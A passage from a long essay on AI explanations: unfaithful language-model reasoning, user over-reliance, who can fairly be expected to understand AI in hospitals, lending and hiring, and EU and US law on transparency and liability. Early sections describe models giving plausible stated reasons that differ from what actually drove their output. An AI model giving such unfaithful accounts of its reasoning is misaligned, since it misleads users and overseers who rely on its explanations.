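In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and the probability did not change. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%. The two remarks look equally important. Du and colleagues asked other language models to pick out the steps that mattered. The more capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was achievable. Training helped mainly with reasoning that led to wrong answers.

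Small language models solving mathematics problems often wrote out their working after the outcome was more or less settled. In 61% of one model's responses in extended reasoning mode, the model was more likely than not to reach the correct answer from the first step onward. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the proportions may differ for larger models and other tasks.

### Why fluency hides the gap

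A nurse who can't follow a chart usually knows it and may ask a colleague. A clear sentence about lactate doesn't alert him to a problem, because it reads the same whether or not lactate affected the estimate. People tend to judge an explanation by whether it is coherent and fits what they already know, and language models are good at producing such text. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that readable but unfaithful explanations can give users unjustified confidence and hide the ways a model fails.

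Being able to ask questions helps users only to a limited extent. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) cites early studies in which people understood a model better after a conversation than after reading a fixed display. It also cites the concern that eloquent answers strengthen people's illusion of understanding. If someone doubts a stated reason and asks why, a language model can give another equally plausible reason that is no more faithful than the first.

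Whether an explanation shows how the model reached its answer matters more for some questions than for others. A student with a logic question can judge the argument on its merits, however the model reached its answer. A recruiter who needs to know whether she is discriminating has to know why the model rejected an applicant. If it did so because of the chess club but its explanation mentions a lack of leadership experience, she may check the application, find no such experience, and approve the rejection. She could not discover the real reason by studying that one explanation more carefully. To find it, the model's makers or auditors would have to run the model on many altered applications.

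### Giving readers the evidence

If the stated reasons may not be the real ones, a designer can give readers the material to judge the answer themselves. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess a language model's fact-checking verdicts on eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Participants could open two documents on which the model had based each verdict. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, a second saw reasons for the model's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and the model's certainty as a percentage.

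Participants reported using the documents in 67.8% of their decisions, and the two groups with real explanations reported using the explanations in about 60%. Participants used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong, and the kind of explanation made no significant difference to these rates. Explanations did reduce how much people read. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had explanations.

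Reading less isn't necessarily a mistake if the summary is good, and some participants said the explanations helped them spot errors in the AI's logic. Every group had the documents, so the study can't show that they prevented over-reliance. In trial sessions, however, people often concentrated on the documents and neglected the AI, so the researchers introduced a time limit and changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the AI's prediction.

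*Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises work by Kim and colleagues in which explanations could increase people's reliance on a language model's answers, while sources helped them reject wrong ones. Both could also make people less willing to ask follow-up questions, which is a problem for a proposal that relies on dialogue. Sources help only the people who look at them, and Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which participants clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. When Warren and colleagues put their own documents on the same screen, almost everyone opened some.

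Judging evidence also takes skill. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources, and some participants treated statistics as a sign that a document was reliable. But a document can contain accurate numbers that don't support the claim.

### From reading the format to checking the content

If a language model describes the table correctly, the nurse may not need to learn what +0.12 means. He then has to identify the claims in the explanation, work out which ones he could check, and decide whether any is doubtful enough to be worth checking. If the explanation mentions a seizure, he has to know or find out whether the patient had one.

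Good design can make these checks quicker. The sentence about lactate could link to the laboratory result and the time of the sample, and the system could mark anything the language model had added from its general knowledge. But *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of 199 people who searched for information with a chatbot and had fact-checking tools available, stresses that users still decide whether to check an answer. Earlier research it cites finds that this decision depends on their experience, knowledge of AI and digital literacy.

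Users still need skill to judge whether a fluent explanation fits the case, as one of the mock-ups by Meske and colleagues shows. In it, an assistant for wound care recommends a type of dressing, bases its explanation on the wound's fluid and granulation tissue (the new tissue that forms as a wound heals), and supplies text for the patient's record. An experienced nurse can look at the wound and see whether the description fits. A trainee who struggles with German could use such a tool to read the reasons in her own language. But if she doesn't yet know what granulation tissue looks like, she can't tell whether the reasons apply to this patient, and the record will contain a well-written justification whether or not they do.

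## Patients, applicants and hurried staff: who can be asked to understand

The trainee's employer can fairly expect her to learn what granulation tissue looks like, because recognising it is part of the job she is training for. Nobody could fairly expect the same of the patient with the wound. Anyone who holds the competence view therefore has to decide who can fairly be asked to understand a system, as well as what there is to understand.

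A demand for competence is fair if the person chose the role that requires it, can get the training, has time to use what she has learned and has the authority to act on it. Choice matters because people who take a job accept its duties in return for pay and can leave. Training and time matter because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Authority matters because a nurse who recognises wrong advice but may not depart from it can't protect patients from it. These conditions apply to demands and not to offers, so a hospital may give a patient a leaflet about AI, but it wrongs him if his safety depends on his having read it.

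| | Chose the role | Can train for it | Has time | Can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist reading routine scans | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes, if she may overrule the system |
| Emergency physician | Yes | Yes | Before the shift, seldom during a case | Yes |
| Patient | No | Seldom | Depends on the illness | Can refuse treatment |
| Refused applicant | Chose to apply, not to face an AI system | Seldom worth it for one decision | Often, until the deadline for objecting | Only if someone has to reconsider |

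The radiologist comes closest to meeting all four conditions, so the duties that Sand and colleagues propose for her are fair in principle. But she chose radiology perhaps twenty years before her hospital bought the software, so a new duty to understand it is fair only if the hospital also provides training.

### When seconds count

An emergency physician also chose her profession and can train for it, but she may have no time to think about an explanation when she needs one. Wabro, Herrmann and Winkler (2024) use a surgical case in *When time is of the essence* to argue against general calls for explainable AI in medicine. Explanations can contain errors that a doctor will notice only by studying them closely, which she often has no time to do in an emergency. She then has to ignore the explanation or act on it unexamined, which could injure the patient if it is wrong. Wabro concludes in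 *Could XAI harm patients in time-sensitive environments?* that a well-designed opaque system may be ethically preferable to a less well-designed explainable one.

That comparison is uneven, since a well-designed system has an advantage over a poorly designed one whether or not either explains its advice. But the point about time applies to good explanations too. Suppose a system gives wrong advice in 5 of 100 emergencies, and reading its explanation takes 30 seconds and lets doctors catch one of the five errors. One patient benefits, but treatment is delayed by a total of 50 minutes across all 100. If the patients have suspected fractures, the delay is well worth it. If they are bleeding heavily, the delays could do more harm than the error would have, and the balance is worse still if the explanations also lead some doctors to reject correct advice.

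Wabro and his co-authors drew on interviews with software engineers who work in computational cardiology. These engineers are well placed to describe the faults of explanation methods and how hard the faults are to spot, but not what surgeons do with an explanation during an operation. Nor could interviews with them show that an explanation has harmed a patient. The paper's recommendation is accordingly modest, endorsing explanations only where neither scientific evidence nor the judgement of those involved counts against them in the particular setting. Read literally, this would allow explanations in any setting that nobody has studied, which seems too permissive given the paper's argument.

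Experiments suggest that people under pressure rely more on AI. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an experiment in pathology, reliance on the system's advice averaged 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Participants' confidence hardly changed. The difference in reliance is small, and the averages don't show whether the extra reliance was on right or wrong advice. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reports that pressure on crowdworkers could cancel the benefit of explanations. One participant admitted to simply accepting the AI's decision whenever there was a time limit. But the results were mixed, because pressure over payment seemed to offset the harm done by another type of explanation.

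Clinicians who are used to urgent decisions may cope better. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians had limited time to decide whether patients in 12 simulated trauma cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They made correct decisions more often when an AI display summarised the patient's information and added a recommendation than when they had no AI, although some recommendations were wrong. The summary alone brought no significant improvement, but the two displays did not differ significantly from each other, so the recommendation may not have been what helped. Neither display slowed the clinicians down.

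The researchers simulated the AI, and nobody's life depended on the answers. Still, the summary is promising for hurried staff because it shows them patient facts they already know how to read. Some participants used it to spot abnormal values and check their own reasoning. Opinions of the recommendations were sharply divided between participants who liked checking their decisions against them and others who thought they lacked nuance and could bias a doctor.

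The staff with the least time may also be the ones who most want explanations. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review of hospital staff's views, found that staff considered explanations particularly useful for less experienced doctors, on night shifts and when patients could not communicate. A junior doctor alone at night can fairly be expected to have learned in advance what a system is for and where it fails, but not to work out during a resuscitation whether an attribution is faithful, however good her training.

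Writers on ethics have so far given little help with this conflict. In *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare*, Lim, Siddiqui and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 papers and found that most discussed usual topics such as transparency and bias, with little attention to urgency. The reviewers suggest that urgency might justify more flexible standards and high stakes stricter ones. But many emergencies are both urgent and high-stakes, so the two principles conflict.

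### What patients can use

Patients often have more time than a trauma team, but most know less medicine and are worried about their own health. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) describes a radiologist whose system gives a nodule in a patient's lung an 87% probability of being malignant and displays a heat map. When the patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, the radiologist realises that she doesn't know either.

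A technically accurate explanation might not help a patient take part in decisions about his own care. Between 22% and 58% of people in the EU report difficulty finding, understanding and using the health information they need, and Ankolekar notes that many highly educated people also struggle with medical statistics. More detail can make this worse, because overloaded patients tend to disengage and leave the decision to the doctor.

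Ankolekar proposes that an explanation for patients should cover what the system recommends and for which decision, how confident it is and what that means in practice, its main limitations, and the alternatives. For the 87%, the radiologist might say that of 100 people with this score, about 87 turned out to have cancer, if tests on similar patients support that. She could add that a biopsy would settle the question and, if true, that the system is less accurate for people with scarred lungs. The explanation succeeds if the patient can answer questions about these points after the appointment. Hospitals would do well to adopt this test, which assesses the people who explain rather than the patient. Ankolekar's article is a commentary, though, and doesn't test the proposal.

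Patients in Germany made similar requests. *Patients' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence Acceptance, Challenges, and Use in Medical Care* (Gundlack, Thiel and colleagues, 2025) reports on six focus groups with 35 people aged 23 to 92, most of whom had no experience of AI in medicine. Participants wanted systems that people without technical or medical knowledge could use, explanations adapted to the reader and available in several languages, and help from staff. They accepted some training for patients who use AI on their own, but one suggested that ten minutes should be enough and that a week-long course would put most people off.

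Participants expected more of doctors, who they thought would need training or qualifications, though they disagreed about whether doctors should arrange this themselves. They also insisted on human supervision, partly because they considered AI's decisions incomprehensible and thought doctors better able to judge whether a result suited a particular patient. So these patients asked for competent doctors and did not ask to become competent users themselves, which fits the four conditions well. The groups were small and leaned towards people of higher social status, and patients with less education might have asked for more help.

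### Lay readers who spotted bad reasons

Patients increasingly see their own medical records, and some explanations may help them understand what they read. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology reports*, Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,302 people online and asked each to judge whether a sentence from a radiology report described a normal or abnormal finding. Some worked alone, some saw an AI prediction, and some also saw which words had most influenced the prediction, such as "normal" and "clear" for a finding predicted to be normal.

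Three people judged each sentence under each condition, and the researchers used the majority's answer. Explanations made the clearest difference for sentences that most unaided readers got wrong. The table shows how often the majority was right about these sentences with AI support.

| AI prediction | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 76.4% | 88.9% |
| Wrong | 25% | 50% |

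The second row is surprising because explanations of wrong advice have often made no difference or done harm. When the system was wrong, it sometimes listed words such as "left" or "canal" as signs of an abnormality. Genc and colleagues think these poor reasons made readers doubt the prediction, and then their own first impression, which agreed with it. Nobody needs training to see that "left" is not a symptom. A language model explaining the same wrong prediction would probably have given a more sensible reason, and readers would not have had that warning.

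The finding needs some caution because an accuracy of 50% on a question with two possible answers is no better than chance. The researchers also inferred first impressions from the answers of people who worked without AI, rather than observing anyone change their mind. Only 184 of the 1,048 majority answers concerned sentences that unaided readers had misjudged, and explanations had no significant effect for the other sentences. The participants were reading about strangers, and judging a sentence normal or abnormal is very different from deciding on an operation.

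Groups who rated their own understanding of health matters more highly were more often right, but self-rated knowledge of AI made no significant difference. If that holds for real patients, teaching them to read a medical report would help them more than teaching them about algorithms.

### Different levels for doctors and patients

A patient can consent to treatment without understanding it as fully as the doctor does. In *Levels of explicability for medical artificial intelligence*, Ursin, Lindner and colleagues (2023) apply this principle to AI by distinguishing four levels of information, each answering a different question.

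| Level | Question |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Did the doctor use an AI system? |
| Intelligibility | How do AI systems work in general? |
| Interpretability | How does this system work, and for whom does it work badly? |
| Explainability | Why did it give this result for this patient? |

The patient is always entitled to disclosure, because a doctor who passes off a system's conclusion as her own deceives him. Beyond that, he can say how much more he wants to know, if anything. Doctors should be able to offer all four levels. They need to know why a system reached its result because they use that result to justify their own decisions, which they may have to defend to colleagues.

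How much doctors should explain depends on the stakes as well as the patient's wishes. Ursin and colleagues want doctors to explain more when a decision leads to invasive treatment, is hard to reverse or could reduce the patient's quality of life. They call for the highest level of explanation when a system detects lung cancer, because the finding can lead to surgery, but only disclosure when a system estimates a person's age from an X-ray.

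This division of labour is fair, but patients can only ask for what they know to be missing. A woman with dark skin may not think to ask whether developers trained a skin cancer system mainly on pale skin. Ursin and colleagues partly deal with this by requiring doctors to find out which groups a system works badly for and to warn the patients concerned, so some patients are owed more than disclosure even if they ask nothing.

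The other weakness is that doctors may be unable to reach the top level. Most of the clinicians in the cachexia interviews could not use the explanation themselves, so they could hardly have told a patient why the system had flagged him. A duty to explain is fair to doctors only if makers give them explanations they can follow. Otherwise an honest doctor should tell the patient that she doesn't know why the system gave its result, and then give her own view of the result.

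### What a refused applicant can contest

A patient can turn down the treatment a system recommends, but someone refused by a bank, an employer or a benefits office can only try to get the decision changed. *Artificial intelligence explainability*, which sets out who needs explanations and why, accordingly lists only one reason why the person who receives a prediction needs an explanation, which is to challenge the prediction. Expert users also need explanations for other reasons, such as confidence and control.

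How much an applicant has to understand depends on what is wrong with the decision. Suppose a bank writes to a woman that it would have approved her loan if she had earned 3,000 euros more. If the letter also gives the income the bank used as 24,000 euros, and she actually earns 27,000, she will see the mistake at once and can prove it with her payslips. She doesn't need to know anything about AI, and the bank's engineers could not have found the error by inspecting the model. If the letter leaves out the income figure, she may conclude that she earns too little.

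The person affected by a decision may also know something that makes a correct fact misleading. A gap in a job applicant's work history might count against him even though he spent the time caring for his father. He can say so only if the explanation mentions the gap.

No applicant, however, can detect discrimination from her own refusal letter. Suppose a bank approves 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 45 of 100 equally creditworthy applicants from another. The bank could send every refused applicant a true statement about her income or debts, and none of these statements would reveal the gap. Detecting it takes data on many applicants, so asking any one of them to do it would be pointless and unfair.

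Applicants might also make the mistakes that Jin and colleagues and Xuan and colleagues found among laypeople. An applicant who mistook an influential feature for a cause might close a credit card because the letter mentioned how many she had, without improving her chances. She might also fail to notice what the letter left open. But the participants in those studies had nothing at stake, and someone who badly needs a loan might read more carefully, or be too upset to. Neither study asked anyone to contest a decision, which also requires being able to turn a reason into an objection that the bank has to answer.

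It is therefore fair to expect an applicant to check the facts about her own life if the letter states them plainly and gives her enough time. Whether her objection changes anything then depends on someone with the authority to reopen the case.

### Advisers and advocates

Both the design view and the competence view leave room for someone else to do some of the understanding for the affected person. People who face a tax demand or a lawsuit often rely on someone else to understand it. A debt adviser, a trade union representative or a patient advocate could do the same for decisions made with AI. Advisers chose their role and can train for it, so it is fair to expect more of them than of their clients.

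Training an adviser also takes less time than training every client. If it takes 20 hours to learn how the local banks' scoring systems work and an adviser helps 200 clients, that is six minutes of training per client. If each client had to learn the same things, they would spend 4,000 hours in total. Advisers also improve with practice, which a person who is refused one loan doesn't get.

Patients would naturally turn to their doctor for advice, but she can advise them well only if she has formed her own opinion. Ankolekar warns that a clinician who has already deferred to the system may present its conclusion as an independent assessment. Hospitals could train other staff to guide patients, as Ankolekar and the German focus groups suggest. But these staff would work for the organisation that bought the system, so a patient who wants to dispute the system's advice may need someone independent.

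Advisers can't do everything for an applicant. She still has to know that there is a decision she can contest, and she has to find help before the deadline. This is hardest for people who can't pay for help or don't speak the language well. She also has to supply the facts, since only she knows about the missing 3,000 euros. The adviser, in turn, can explain only what she has been told. She meets mainly people whom the bank has refused, so she may notice the same odd reason in many letters, but she can't work out the bank's approval rates for different groups unless it gives her the figures.

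## What the law requires of makers, employers and users

The law determines whether the adviser can get those figures from the bank, whether a hospital must train the nurses who read the sepsis alert, and whether the alert's maker must give them readable information. The most detailed rules are in the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and attaches its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring. It can also be high-risk because it is, or is part of, a regulated product that needs third-party assessment, as many medical devices do.

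Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026 and August 2027, but the technical standards were late, and in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the purposes listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private hospital could therefore keep using an old sepsis alert for years without these duties applying. The exemption might also discourage a maker from redesigning a confusing display, if the redesign counted as a significant change.

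### What makers must provide

*Article 13* of the EU's amended AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems that are "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is whoever uses a system under their own authority, so when a nurse uses a hospital's system, the deployer is the hospital. The maker must also supply clear instructions that give the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. This information covers much of what Theunissen and Browning want from an institutional explanation.

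A hospital's purchasing department might understand these instructions while nobody on the ward sees them. *Article 14* concerns the people the hospital assigns to oversee the system. The maker must enable them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand what the system can and cannot do, to interpret its output correctly, to override it and to stop it. The maker can build the necessary measures into the product, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both. Article 14 sets no general preference between these approaches, so the maker could redesign the lactate display or tell the hospital to teach nurses what +0.12 means.

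The maker must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a weak safeguard, since wrong advice misled even the physicians in Pakistan whose course had covered critical evaluation of AI output. Article 14 does require that people can oversee the system "effectively". A regulator could take this to mean that makers must test whether users catch errors, but the article sets no minimum for how many they must catch.

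### Whether the Act requires explainable methods

Freyer and colleagues (BMC Medical Ethics, 2024) interpret the Act as requiring explainable methods. Others point out that it sets no specific level of explainability.

*Recital 72*, in the preamble, gives the first reading some support by saying that makers should design high-risk systems so that deployers can understand how they work. But a recital only guides interpretation, and the wording of Article 13 is looser. It requires "an appropriate type and degree of transparency", and the instructions have to describe a system's capacity to explain its outputs only "where applicable". Those two words would be unnecessary if every high-risk system had to have that capacity. The appliedAI Institute's engineering guide, *Transparency and Provision of Information*, takes the middle position that explainability techniques help meet Article 13.

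The second reading fits the text better. Article 13 requires that the hospital be able to interpret the output and use it properly, but does not prescribe a method. The maker of an opaque alert could perhaps meet this requirement by reporting how many patients with a score of 0.25 turned out to have sepsis and what staff should do at that score. Technical standards may settle the matter in practice, since makers who follow the official ones are presumed to comply with the Act.

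### What employers must do for their staff

*Article 26* sets out the employer's main duty. A hospital that uses a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and give them the support they need. It must also follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think the system endangers patients even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the maker or distributor and the authorities.

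Training and authority are two of the conditions that make it fair to demand competence, and "support" could include a third, time. But the Act doesn't define the necessary competence or specify who on a ward counts as an overseer. A hospital might give that role to one senior doctor, and the nurses who see the alert every night would then have only the protection of Article 4.

Article 4 covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones, and has applied since February 2025. It originally required makers and deployers to do what they could to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* describes a November 2025 proposal as replacing this requirement with encouragement. The European Parliament resisted, voting 569 to 45 for a negotiating position under which makers would still have had to help improve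 their staff's AI literacy, according to its summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

The final text, a compromise, has required makers and deployers since 27 July 2026 to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate systems for them. They must take account of what these staff and operators already know, the setting, and the people on whom the system will be used. Under a newly added sentence, they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of literacy. The European Union justified the change by citing the burden on companies, particularly smaller ones.

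Article 4 is still binding, but it now requires only an effort, and a modest course may be enough. The practical loss is smaller than it looks, because hospitals have no validated test of AI literacy and could hardly have proved that a nurse's level was sufficient. The wording of Article 26 also hasn't changed, so from August 2028 a hospital that assigns an untrained person to oversee a sepsis alert can't defend itself by arguing that Article 4 guarantees no particular level of AI literacy.

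### What a refused customer can demand

A woman in Austria, known in court documents as CK, wanted a mobile phone contract for 10 euros a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her creditworthiness insufficient. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (Recent Developments in European Consumer Law, 2025) reports that her credit score was actually good. She complained to the data protection authority, and the dispute went to court.

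The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court found that the company had not given CK this information, as SCL reports in *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025). A court in Vienna then had to determine what the company had to tell her, and asked the EU Court of Justice. On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court answered that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

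The company therefore had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied in a way that let CK understand which of her personal data it had used and how. Handing over the formula would not have been enough, because a complex formula is neither concise nor intelligible to most people, and CK could not have used it to find a mistake. The Court rejected a detailed description of every step for the same reason. It suggested that it might be enough to tell someone the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation like the bank's letter about 3,000 euros. The judgment thus requires the company to make the logic understandable to customers who don't know statistics.

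Companies often reply that their scoring methods are trade secrets. Under the judgment, a company that makes this claim must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests on both sides (Arthur Cox, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, 2025).

This right applies only to fully automated decisions, although the Court had held in an earlier case, SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. *Article 86* of the AI Act extends to decisions in which a person plays a larger part. If a bank or employer bases a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful, she can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The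 corresponding recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*, refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output, so a recruiter who only glanced at a ranking might not owe the applicant an explanation.

The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, but it did postpone the rule that classifies the Annex III systems as high-risk, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use the new right to an explanation before December 2027. Once people can use it, the right may also affect design, because a bank that has to explain its decisions will want a system whose maker can supply the reasons.

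Neither right would give the adviser the bank's approval rates for different groups. The Omnibus lets banks, under strict conditions, process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias in their systems, but it doesn't require them to look for bias. National bodies that enforce equality law can go through the authority that supervises the market to request the documents that makers and deployers keep under the Act. The adviser's best option may be to take her pile of similar refusal letters to one of those bodies.

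### Refusal notices in the United States

American lenders have long had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, they must state their specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that her score was too low is not enough. The regulation's official commentary requires the reasons to be factors the lender actually scored, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to repaying a loan.

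That amounts to a legal duty of faithfulness, but the notice need not be very informative. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. Lenders also have some choice over which factors to name, because under the commentary they may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for either people who only just passed or all applicants. Suppose she gets 20 points for income and 30 for credit history.

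| | Income | Credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 20 | 30 |
| Average of those who just passed | 25 | 40 |
| Average of all applicants | 32 | 38 |

She falls furthest short on credit history (by 10 points) when compared with applicants who only just passed, but on income (by 12) when compared with all applicants. Two lenders with the same scoring system could therefore lawfully put different reasons first. The figures are invented, but feature attribution has the same problem, because its results also depend on the choice of baseline. An applicant who wants to improve her chances would not know which comparison the lender had made.

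### The FDA's test for decision-support software

In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates clinical software as a medical device depends on how the law defines a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from that definition, as the agency notes in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version of this guidance was issued on 29 January 2026 and replaced one from 6 January, according to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

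Software must meet four criteria to be exempt. It must not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment, it must work with medical information such as patient records, and it must support a healthcare professional's decisions. The fourth criterion concerns explanation. According to the statute, as quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy, the software must be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when diagnosing or treating a patient.

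According to another law firm, Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that makers meet this criterion by stating the software's intended use, the patients it is for, the inputs it needs and, in plain language, how they developed and validated the algorithm. Most of this information describes the system as a whole rather than a single output.

Software that fails the test is still legal, but it becomes what Cooley, in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), calls "device" software, which the FDA regulates. The FDA therefore oversees the product only when a doctor can't check the basis of its advice herself. In effect, the law accepts either of the two safeguards in the dispute Holm describes, explanation or validation.

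The first safeguard depends on how well the doctor checks, but the test is based on what the maker intends, not on what doctors do. The Italian specialists accepted most of the wrong COVID-19 predictions even though they had three explanations in front of them. The exemption also applies only to software for professionals. A maker that offered the same recommendations and explanation to patients could not use it, so the statute presupposes a competent reader. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the revised guidance still does not address tools for patients.

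Even a competent reader needs time to review the basis of a recommendation. The FDA's previous guidance treated urgency as a reason why software failed the third criterion. The 2026 guidance makes it part of the fourth, because a professional may be unable to do this review when the decision is time-critical. The FDA will also consider how automated the software is, according to the National Law Review. The FDA has not defined "time-critical", but an alert meant to bring someone quickly to a patient with a life-threatening condition probably qualifies. The maker of the sepsis alert should therefore expect the FDA to regulate the alert, however good its explanation is.

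### The sepsis alert under European law

In Europe, the sepsis alert would normally be medical device software that needs outside assessment, and therefore high-risk from August 2028.

| | Main duties or rights under the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Make the estimate interpretable, state its accuracy and limits, enable staff to oversee it | August 2028 |
| Hospital | Support staff's AI literacy | Already applies |
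| Hospital | Assign oversight to competent people with authority, monitor the alert, keep logs | August 2028 |
| Nurse | None directly, but professional duties under national law | Already applies |
| Patient | No right to an explanation on an ordinary ward | – |

The patient has no right to an explanation under Article 86 because that article covers only the purposes listed in Annex III. The duty in Article 26 to tell people that a system is helping to make decisions about them has the same limit. Annex III does include the triage of emergency patients, so if the emergency department used the same software to decide whom to see first, a patient there might be entitled to an explanation. A patient elsewhere in the hospital would have to rely on national rules about informed consent, since data protection law helps little if a clinician really makes the decision.

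The division of duties between maker and hospital could still change. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law, including medical device law, protects people at least as well as the AI Act, so that some of the Act's duties can be limited. It may limit the duties in Articles 13 and 14 but not those in Articles 4 and 26. The maker might then answer for the readability of its display mainly under medical device law, while the AI Act would still require the hospital to find competent overseers. The Commission may not use this power to reduce the overall level of protection.

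### Who answers for a misread alert

An injured patient has to seek compensation under the law on negligence or defective products, because the AI Act does not provide it. The result depends on why the clinician misread the alert.

Suppose a hospital's protocol is to start antibiotics when the estimated risk of sepsis is above 0.12. A doctor sees an estimate of 0.25, learns that a seizure has raised the patient's lactate, and subtracts the 0.12 shown beside lactate. She gets 0.13 and starts treatment. The correct estimate for a typical lactate is 0.09, and with that figure she would have waited for a repeat test. The patient turns out not to have sepsis, but has a severe and unforeseeable allergic reaction to the drug.

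The doctor is negligent if she fell below the standard of a reasonably careful colleague. If hardly any of her colleagues know that a contribution is not a predicted change, a court is unlikely to blame her for not knowing it. That could change as training spreads, because courts are less likely to excuse a mistake that most doctors have learned to avoid. In many countries the hospital must pay for its employees' negligence even if it did nothing wrong. It may also be at fault if it never passed on the maker's warnings, and from 2028 a patient's lawyer could cite Article 26 as evidence of what it should have done.

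To win a claim against the maker, the patient would have to show that the alert was defective. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It requires courts to consider a product's presentation and instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. If the maker could have foreseen that doctors would subtract the figures, a display that encourages this may well be defective. A breach of mandatory safety rules, which could include Article 13 once it applies, can lead a court to presume a defect.

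Under the directive, a mistake by the doctor also doesn't reduce what the maker owes the patient. The maker can only try to recover part of the money from the doctor or the hospital under national law. This gives the doctor some protection against the moral crumple zone, but it doesn't help her if her professional body investigates her.

American law, most of it state law, is less favourable to the patient on this point. Courts in many states apply the "learned intermediary" rule, under which the maker of a drug or device generally meets its duty to warn patients by adequately warning their doctor. Three printed sentences about what a contribution does not mean might therefore protect the maker and leave the doctor more exposed to liability. The rule doesn't excuse a defective design, but courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product in design-defect claims. Few if any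 courts have ruled on a misread AI explanation.

Wherever the patient sues, he has to prove that the misreading made a difference, so he needs to know what the screen showed when the doctor decided. The logs that the AI Act requires could help, but the hospital may delete them after six months unless other law requires it to keep them longer. A patient who first hears about the alert a year later may find only the doctor's note in his record.
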